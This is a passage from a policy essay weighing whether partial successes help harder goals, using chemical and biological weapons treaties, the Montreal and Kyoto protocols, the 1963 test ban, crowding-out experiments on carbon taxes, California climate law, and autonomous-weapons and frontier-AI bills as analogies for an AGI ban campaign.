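Chemical weapons negotiators had more time to learn what inspections would involve. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* mentions working meetings at chemical weapons sites in Tooele in the United States in 1986 and Shikhany in the Soviet Union in 1987. In 1989 and 1990, British officials tested whether they could accept challenge inspections at their defence facilities, including some linked to nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *Bioweapons protocol update*, credits them with pioneering "managed access", which lets inspectors into a sensitive site while the host protects secrets unrelated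 to the inspection. Negotiators then wrote the method into the chemical treaty.

The United States was already demanding reliable verification of a chemical ban in 1970, before the biological treaty existed, so these provisions shouldn't be attributed to that treaty's failure. The demand arose because chemical weapons had military value, which gave every state a reason to worry about cheating. The Soviet violations probably strengthened the demand.

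Contrary to the experience argument, the more useful lessons went from the harder problem, chemical weapons, to the easier one, biological weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2024) looked back at the failed biological protocol after chemical stockpiles had been destroyed, and concluded that the biological treaty's weakness had wasted two decades. The biological negotiators had signed their treaty before anyone had worked out how to inspect a laboratory, so they had little to teach about the hardest part of the chemical treaty.

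## The ozone treaty as a model for climate treaties

Climate negotiators were better placed to learn from an easier treaty than the chemical weapons negotiators had been. When the climate talks started around 1990, governments had just agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and climate negotiators copied much of its design. If experience with an easier problem helps with a harder one of the same kind, it should have helped here.

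Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. Like ozone loss, climate change comes from gases that can last for decades or longer and do harm far from where people release them, and no country can solve either problem alone.

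### From Vienna to Kyoto

The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a framework treaty, which sets out principles and leaves firm obligations to later agreements called protocols. It covered only broad matters such as cooperation on research, according to the fact sheet *Protecting the ozone layer*. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added firm obligations, starting with a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. In 1990 its parties agreed to phase out several CFCs.

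The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* how unlikely this had seemed. The European Community opposed controls, partly to protect its chemical companies, and the talks were deadlocked through 1984. The US position had begun to change in 1983, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus, whose early lawsuits Weick admired, had returned to run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

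Governments followed the same sequence for climate. The UN climate convention of 1992 was a framework without binding limits, mainly because the United States resisted them. In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate limits. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012.

The climate negotiators knew they were borrowing from the ozone treaty. A 1996 paper from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), prepared for the group drafting what became the Kyoto Protocol, reviewed ways to extend a treaty and gave the Montreal Protocol's amendments as examples. Some people also worked on both problems, including Robert Reinstein, a former trade official who was chief US negotiator for the climate convention and for the Montreal Protocol in the early 1990s, according to the oral-history archive ADST. Despite his experience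 with ozone, the US government did not want the same kind of treaty for the climate.

In both the ozone and climate negotiations, developing countries asked why they should give up something that had helped rich countries grow, and why those who caused the problem should not pay (Foreign Service Journal, 2010). The Montreal Protocol gave them a fund and longer deadlines, while the Kyoto Protocol required no emissions cuts from them. This was one of several ways Kyoto departed from the Montreal model.

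| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Production and consumption of named chemicals | Emissions of six kinds of gas from whole economies |
| How long the cuts last | Permanently | Five years |
| Poor countries | Easier limits at first, then the same end point | No limits |
| Money for poor countries | A fund that covers the cost of complying | Credits for individual projects |
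| Countries that stay out | A ban on trade in the chemicals and in products containing them | No penalty |

The lack of limits for poor countries did a lot of damage to the climate treaty. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries in the same period. Yet the Senate had unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. The exemption therefore probably mattered to senators mainly because the climate treaty would be expensive.

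In terms of the break-even model, practicing on ozone took almost nothing away from climate policy, because governments negotiated the ozone treaty for its own sake and mostly before the climate talks began. The practice was also recent and involved some of the same people. This makes the poor result at Kyoto more discouraging for the experience argument.

### Few producers against a whole economy

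A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont was the largest. DuPont had attacked the science in the 1970s, but by 1986 it was making progress on substitutes and supported an international freeze. These companies were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Consumers also had little to lose. Worry over the news had led Americans to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before any ban.

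Carbon dioxide comes mostly from burning fossil fuels, which supplied most of the world's energy in the 1990s. A coal plant lasts forty or fifty years, and coal companies had no substitute of their own to sell. The required change is also much larger than for ozone. The Kyoto Protocol called for a cut of about 5%, but the economist Scott Barrett (2008) explained in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that carbon dioxide will stop accumulating in the long run only if net emissions fall to zero, which he thought would take a technological revolution.

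Sunstein compared what US officials could have expected from each treaty. His ozone figures come from the EPA, and his climate figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if every party complies | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
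| Costs in either case | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and lost from Kyoto even with full compliance. Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected the disease to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with them.

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The EPA used a low discount rate, which gave benefits to future generations almost as much weight as present ones. Sunstein acknowledged that a lower rate would greatly raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. He was describing what officials believed at the time, but he himself thought a well-designed climate treaty would be in the world's interest. Kyoto's benefits also look small because the treaty did so little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce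 warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. But these factors don't as easily explain why Kyoto's costs were more than ten times higher.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more extensive the remedies must be. The objection seems right, but it mostly helps explain Sunstein's numbers.

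Governments' changes of position also suggest that interests mattered more than experience. The United States led on ozone and held back on climate, while the European Community did the reverse. If success with ozone had taught governments to want strong treaties, the United States should have been the keenest to have one on climate. Several European promises were also easier to keep than they looked. German emissions had already fallen by 10% when Germany accepted its Kyoto target, because much of East German industry had collapsed. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions were already 30% below that.

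### Trade measures and participation

Barrett accepted that ozone was an easier problem, but thought comparisons like Sunstein's left out the treaty's design. He also remarked that ozone looks easy "only in hindsight", which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to pick an easy practice problem in advance. In his view, an environmental treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, all at the same time. A treaty can always achieve two of these by giving up the third.

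The Montreal Protocol achieved all three, largely through its trade ban. The ban would stop members from trading CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with non-members, which made staying out costly. The threat was credible because carrying it out would also protect members from losing factories to non-member countries. It worked so well that members never had to impose the ban.

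Kyoto's drafters could not copy Montreal's trade ban. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making two identical steel beams may have produced very different emissions, depending on how each factory got its electricity. Montreal's negotiators had run into the same difficulty. They had intended to extend the ban from products containing CFCs to products made with them, but dropped the idea when experts said it was impracticable. A climate treaty would have depended on this kind of ban. A cruder threat, such as tariffs on everything a country sells, might have started a trade war.

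Kyoto's penalty was weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could refuse to join that period or insist on a generous new limit first. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25% above it, and the government had given up on the target.

Barrett concluded that negotiators should write separate climate treaties for individual gases and industries, each with whatever enforcement suits it. *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), his pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange, added that the parties to the Montreal Protocol set their targets after advice from a panel of people who worked closely with the affected industries. Companies had a reason to invent substitutes because they knew the parties would probably then ban the old chemicals. A single limit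 on all of an economy's greenhouse gases gives no company such a clear signal.

Later climate talks moved away from Kyoto's design, but not towards Barrett's. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. In 2024, Barrett and others were still calling for narrow, binding climate agreements modelled on Montreal, as Project Syndicate reported.

### What good compliance shows

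In the early 1990s, scholars of international law noticed that states generally kept their treaties even when nobody punished violations. They thought most breaches came from unclear wording or a lack of money and staff, and that advice and aid would therefore work better than sanctions. If they were right, good compliance with easy treaties would be some reason for optimism about compliance with hard ones.

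Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that kept its budget. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their commitments, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

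On this view, the important thing about a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Each country gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more for a while if it cheats. To sustain a 5% cut, each country only has to threaten to suspend the deal for two periods after a violation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threat has to be more severe. In their example, even a threat to abandon the deal forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

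They counted Montreal among the shallow treaties. Most of the reductions in CFCs came before countries had ratified it, and they cited research suggesting that the treaty mainly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. If so, its nearly perfect compliance is little evidence that countries would comply with a climate treaty requiring deeper cuts than polluters would otherwise accept.

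Kyoto's record fits this argument well. The treaty ran into trouble with the countries that it required to make real cuts. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets for 2008 to 2012, but some did so by buying credits, including from countries whose emissions had fallen for economic reasons. As Barrett had warned, buying such credits may not reduce emissions at all. So compliance with Kyoto was good too, but global emissions kept rising.

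Several writers have since given reasons to think that Montreal was deeper than Downs and colleagues believed. Sunstein doubted, in a footnote, that all the early cuts would have happened without the treaty, because governments and companies expected binding limits. Durwood Zaelke, who runs an institute that promotes fast climate action, said in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. Even Barrett, whose 1994 work Downs and colleagues had cited as evidence that the treaty changed little, wrote in 2008 that its design had made a huge difference.

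The EPA expected the world to lose 49% of its ozone by 2100 if the United States alone cut CFCs, against 1.2% with the treaty. This comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, since other rich countries would have made some cuts without it. But CFC use was growing in developing countries, which would have had much less reason to stop without the treaty's fund and its threat of trade restrictions.

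These replies defend Montreal without refuting the general argument. If the treaty was deep, it was also one of the few environmental treaties backed by a serious threat, as Downs and colleagues would predict. Nuclear arms control is a harder case for them. They conceded that the US-Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 required large cuts without enforcement provisions, but suggested that the cuts were less impressive than they looked because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation is hard to accept for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

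### The Kigali Amendment

The success with ozone created a new climate problem. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many of them warm the planet hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

The Kyoto Protocol originally covered HFCs, but did so badly. It let rich countries meet their targets partly by paying for cuts in poor ones, and many of the resulting credits went to factories that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerant. Barrett cited a calculation that paying directly for the destruction of HFC-23 would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant.

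Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol would control such gases better. A year later, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the protocol itself. Governments agreed on an amendment to do this in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. The amendment keeps Montreal's binding schedules, its fund and its longer deadlines for developing countries. India, for example, must freeze its HFC use in 2028 and reduce it by 85% by 2047.

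If every country carries out the Kigali Amendment in full, it should avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to a UN-backed assessment reported in The Indian Express's *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). That is at least ten times the effect that Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto, although the estimate assumes that nobody would otherwise control HFCs. The ozone treaty had already helped the climate by accident, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. A study that Barrett cited found that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

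The ozone treaty therefore helped climate policy much more when governments added HFCs to it than when they copied it to address the whole climate problem. HFCs suited the treaty because they were another set of refrigerants, and the industry had replaced its refrigerants before. The Kigali Amendment does not cover carbon dioxide from power stations, cars or steelworks, so it is weak evidence that success with an easier problem makes the rest of a harder one easier to solve.

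allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reported that 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, including the United States, China and India. The 22 that had not ratified it included Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, had hoped all 198 would ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October.

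Money is a bigger problem. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier contributions. Estimates of the need ranged from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The previous three-year budget was $965 million. KT Press also reported a discrepancy between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and those scientists infer from atmospheric measurements.

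## Whether partial success weakens demand for the rest

The parties to the Montreal Protocol kept adding to it, and since 2016 their additions have included greenhouse gases. But once governments have dealt with the part of a problem that everyone notices, people may be satisfied and put little pressure on them to deal with the rest. This fear was behind Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention. If the fear is justified, winning an easier case could leave campaigners worse off than if they had never fought it, which would make the gain g in the break-even model negative.

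### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the fallout drifted around the world. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) recounts that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to show up in wheat and milk in 1959. By the end of that year, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing that the three governments had begun in 1958.

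The governments were also negotiating a complete ban, but they disagreed about inspections. Inspections mattered mainly for underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes when recorded from a distance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. That August they settled for the easier part, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground tests legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

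The figures below combine the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* with the breakdown by test type in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*.

| Tests | Atmospheric or underwater | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, to the end of 1963 | 455 | 136 |
| The same three countries, after 1963 | 0 | 1,199 |
| Other countries, to the end of 1963 | 4 | 5 |
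| Other countries, after 1963 | 69 | 188 |

After 1963 the three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere and under water, but they carried out twice as many tests as before. Many of the underground explosions also vented radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association. France and China, which never joined, conducted all 69 of the later atmospheric tests.

Boyer notes that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. This somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the earlier period included most of the temporary halt. But the pace still rose if the halt is left out, from about 24 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to about 42 a year between 1964 and 1971. One reason is that President Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff an extensive underground programme in return for their support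 for the treaty. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

### What happened to public concern

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, attracted 25 in spring 1964 and disbanded.

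Besides the treaty, Boyer considers enthusiasm for nuclear power, the reassuring theory of deterrence, and the Vietnam War as possible causes. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. The leading anti-testing group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name that year.

Vietnam is a better explanation of why concern stayed low than of why it fell. One student group in Wisconsin had switched to Vietnam by the autumn of 1963, but the war's major escalation came only in February 1965. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had noticed the change of mood by January 1964. He attributed it to the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with the Soviet Union. The last two were good reasons to worry less about war,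 so some of the decline in concern was probably a sensible response to lower risk.

Still, the treaty seems to have removed the part of the problem that ordinary people noticed. Parents who worried about strontium-90 in milk had got what they wanted. The remaining campaigners had to oppose underground tests in Nevada that most voters never saw, and an arms race that had become technical and remote.

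### The long road to a complete ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain resumed talks on a comprehensive test ban in October 1977, fourteen years after the partial one. According to NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Tests in the Atmosphere*, the United States announced in 1982 that it would not continue the talks. Serious multilateral negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing.

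The negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and did not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). This was 33 years after the partial treaty.

The comprehensive treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and its prospects there have not improved since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.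 The ban has still mostly worked in practice, since North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

The dispute over inspections began before the partial treaty of 1963, so the treaty alone does not explain the delay. Without it, governments might have gone on testing in the atmosphere while they argued about how to inspect underground sites. But the treaty probably made that argument less urgent. It also left the weapons laboratories with a large underground programme to defend.

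### The case that the treaty helped

The historian Lawrence Wittner accepts that public pressure fell once fallout stopped being a major worry. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, he still calls the test ban treaty a turning point. He argues that it reduced hostility between the superpowers and showed that nuclear arms control was feasible. More agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile treaties of the 1970s and later. The world's stock of nuclear weapons eventually fell from 70,000 to roughly 12,500.

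This is a reasonable account of the diplomacy. Governments that had never concluded a significant nuclear agreement found that they could, which is the kind of experience an easy-first strategy is supposed to provide. The account is less convincing on disarmament, because the total number of weapons kept rising until the mid-1980s. Boyer quotes a researcher who observed that the early treaties had not removed a single weapons system except to replace it with a more modern one.

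The large reductions came after a new wave of protest, including a demonstration by perhaps a million people in New York in 1982, and after relations with the Soviet Union had changed. Public concern had therefore returned after about fifteen years, a tolerable setback for a cause with no deadline. For campaigners who accept Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, an equally long lull would use up all the time they have. The later agreements are not secure either. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reported that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

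### Experiments with a carbon tax

We can't know what Americans would have thought in 1965 without the treaty, but an experiment can compare people who are offered a modest policy with similar people who are not. In 2019, three behavioural scientists from Carnegie Mellon and Fordham published six such experiments on climate policy, with about 4,400 participants in total.

The demanding policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The modest one was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. Electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later experiments varied which policy people considered first.

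| Participants and variation | Support for the tax alone, or considered first | Support with the nudge on offer, or considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, of whom half read a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| The other half, who read that it would raise many prices | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, of whom half read about the green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
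| The other half, who read about a pension nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
| 610 people, with the order of the policies varied | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 757 people in the final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in every comparison that involved the green energy nudge. Three of the drops (9, 8 and 10 points before rounding differences) were too small to rule out chance by the usual standard, but the combined result was clear. Expertise did little to prevent this, since the researchers found the same effect among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy.

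The pension nudge made no difference to support for the carbon tax. This suggests that people treated the green energy nudge as a substitute for the tax, and were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The same effect appeared in retirement policy, where considering a pension nudge first cut support for expanding Social Security from 59% to 41%.

Participants in the first experiment rated the nudge as about as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected wishful thinking, because people who want to avoid a painful policy have a reason to overrate a painless one. In the last experiment, before asking about the tax, they told some participants how little the nudge would achieve and others that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the tax went back up to 72% in the first group and was 73% in the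 second. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

The order of the questions affected support for the tax but not for the nudge. Of the people who considered the tax first, 87% were willing to adopt the nudge, compared with 84% of those who didn't. On this evidence, asking for the harder policy first doesn't reduce support for the easier one. But an online participant can approve a carbon tax in a few seconds, whereas a campaign that starts with one may spend years failing to pass it. The decisions were also hypothetical and made minutes after people had read about a nudge, so they can't show how voters feel after living with a modest policy for ten years.

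### Other studies of crowding out

Seth Werfel, a political scientist then at Stanford, found a related effect in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). He surveyed people in Japan, where the government had urged households to save energy after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Stanford News (2017) reported about 12,000 respondents, and Scientific American reported more than 14,000. People who had reported their own energy-saving actions were less willing to support a carbon tax. Werfel argued that the surveys made them feel they had done enough, so they thought the government shouldn't make them do more. The effect appeared regardless of political ideology.

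*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a similar result in the agricultural sector, among people who had first thought about cheap ways to reduce emissions. By contrast, Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology became more concerned about climate change, perhaps because they wanted their opinions to match their actions. In 2021 the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Elke Weber and the environmental scientist Shahzeen Attari reported that drawing attention to personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

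A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, led by Alexander Maki, found that taking one green action slightly increased people's intention to take more but had almost no effect on what they then did. Most of this research concerns later behaviour rather than votes for a tax, so it doesn't contradict the six experiments, but it suggests that crowding out is not a general rule. Crowding out seems most likely when a survey leads people to think that a small step has nearly solved the problem.

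### When early steps build support

Political scientists who study climate laws have often reached the opposite conclusion from the experimenters. In 2017 Jonas Meckling, with the economists Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner, pointed out that the places with the most ambitious climate policies had mostly begun with subsidies and support for new technology rather than a carbon price. These policies created companies that would profit from stricter rules. They also made clean energy cheaper, which reduced the cost of the stricter rules when they came.

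Michael Pahle and colleagues developed the argument in 2018, using Germany and California as their cases. They asked what stops a government from adopting a strict policy today and which early policy would weaken that obstacle. The obstacles included high costs, powerful losers, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will do nothing. On this view, a good first step removes an obstacle to the second, even if it cuts few emissions itself.

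California's laws became stricter over more than twenty years:

- In 2002 the state required its large utilities to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. In 2006 it moved the deadline to 2010.
- Also in 2006, it adopted a law to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and began a programme of solar subsidies worth about $3.3 billion.
- It raised the renewable target to 33% in 2011, 50% in 2015 and 60% in 2018, with the last two due by 2030.
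- In 2013 it started a carbon market, in which companies must hold permits for their emissions. Legislators extended the market to 2030 in a 2017 vote, and to 2045 in 2025.

The clearest sign that the early policies had created allies came in 2010, when investors in clean technology helped to fund the opposition to a proposal to suspend the 2006 climate law until unemployment fell to 5.5%. Two oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of the campaign in favor. Unemployment was then about 12%, which made it a good moment to attack an expensive law, but voters rejected the proposal by 62% to 38%. After eight years of renewable energy rules, most voters still did not think the state had done enough.

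California voters also cared about the environment before any of these laws, so part of the sequence might have happened anyway. The solar industry was still small in 2006, so it better explains why the climate law survived than why it was adopted. And supporters created by a subsidy don't always want the next step. Rooftop solar companies fought hard to keep the generous prices that households received for their surplus power, but in December 2022 regulators decided to cut those prices by about 75% for new customers. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner had warned that companies could capture too much of the money and lock in policies that had outlived their purpose.

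### Conditions for each effect

The experiments and the California case don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measure what individuals say they want, while the sequencing research follows organised groups that lobby for years. A modest policy could make the average voter less interested in a strict one and still make the strict one more likely to pass, if the modest policy also creates a well-funded industry that wants stricter rules.

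The 1963 treaty had the first effect without the second. Hardly anyone stood to make money from a ban on underground tests, while the laboratories and contractors that carried them out had good reason to oppose one. California, by contrast, required its utilities to buy more and more renewable power, and each increase in the target gave the sellers a larger market. So campaigners choosing a first step should ask who would be richer or more secure if the second step passed, and whether those people will have any influence.

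How people understand the first step also matters, though perhaps less than psychologists hope. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a higher goal. This fits the experiment in which an honest description of the nudge restored support for the tax. But Americans had also welcomed the partial test ban as the start of a process that would end the nuclear threat, and the treaty's preamble promised more negotiations, yet their interest still faded. A reminder works when people read it just before they decide, and the public received no yearly reminder that underground tests had increased.

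The pension result is reassuring for anyone who wants to ban gain-of-function research before AGI. Most people regard viruses and AI as separate problems, so a rule on one is unlikely to make them think the government has dealt with the other. But voters who see no connection also won't treat success with pathogens as a reason to regulate AI. A rule is more likely to reduce demand for another on the same subject, as the 2026 funding prohibition might for a law covering private laboratories.

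In that case the first step may have accidentally created some supporters of further regulation. Universities with federal grants, which must now report even privately funded work, could reasonably ask Congress to put their private competitors under the same rules. They could just as easily ask it to relax the rules for everyone, and the microbiologists' complaints about the policy suggest many of them would prefer that.

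## Easier and harder laws within AI governance

Campaigners who want practice for an AGI ban might do better to choose an easier problem within AI. They would deal with many of the same companies and officials, and could reuse definitions they had drafted. The longest-running effort of this kind is the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which use sensors and software to select and attack targets without a human decision.

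### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) that governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI. Both problems involve arms races, secrecy and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. Civilian bodies such as the OECD leave military questions out of their AI work to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the issues that would dominate a race to AGI.

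Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered military powers their easiest chance to cooperate. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and no strong interest group was yet pushing for them. He wanted cooperation to start with small drones that hunt people, which he thought were easy to abuse and gave major powers little military advantage.

A sceptical commenter replied that the weapons would become harder to restrict as they became more useful in battle, and suggested that agreements on civilian AI or supercomputers would be easier. Aguirre answered that such agreements would prove little, because hardly anyone cared about them. He wanted to show that states could agree on something that mattered to their armies.

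Any practice case faces the difficulty that states' agreement is weak evidence if they care little about what they give up, while the case may not be easy if they care a lot. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention, which Aguirre thought was the best precedent, largely because they saw little use for the weapons. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued in 2024 that banned weapons tend to be inhumane and ineffective, and that autonomous weapons are too common and too useful to win support for a ban. They recommended limits on use instead.

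Others doubted that the effort was worthwhile. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian had already urged effective altruists not to spend time on a ban. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* complained that the Future of Life Institute took for granted that some law would help, without showing that one would work.

The sceptics' prediction has held up well so far. Countries have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reported that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. Most other governments wanted one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to 3, and in October 2026 one of its committees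 approved another, in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The convention's review conference met the following month. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations, and a group of experts had already drafted "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop it and recommend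 whether it should be binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) described the result as a softened agreement, and Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

This failure is better evidence about AI than the lack of a pathogen ban was in 2022, because people had campaigned seriously for more than a decade. Some of the governments that resisted would also have to accept an AGI treaty. But armies have a use for drones that pick their own targets and none for an AI that nobody can control, so a government that came to believe in the danger would have a reason to ban AGI that doesn't apply to drones.

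The campaigners did learn that they can get round the consensus rule by taking their treaty to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did in 1996. This tactic would help an AGI ban much less, because a treaty without the United States would leave out the companies closest to building AGI.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American campaigners turned to state law, beginning with a demanding bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A California State Assembly committee paper distinguishes these from automated decision systems, simpler tools that can discriminate when employers or courts rely on them. A law against biased hiring software might be easier to pass, but its drafters would learn little about superintelligence.

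SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. In August 2024, Wiener weakened the bill by dropping a proposed new regulator and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

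Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
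| Who is covered | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Same computing threshold; most duties only for firms with over $500 million in revenue | Models at about the same threshold and cost as SB 1047 | Much as in SB 53 |
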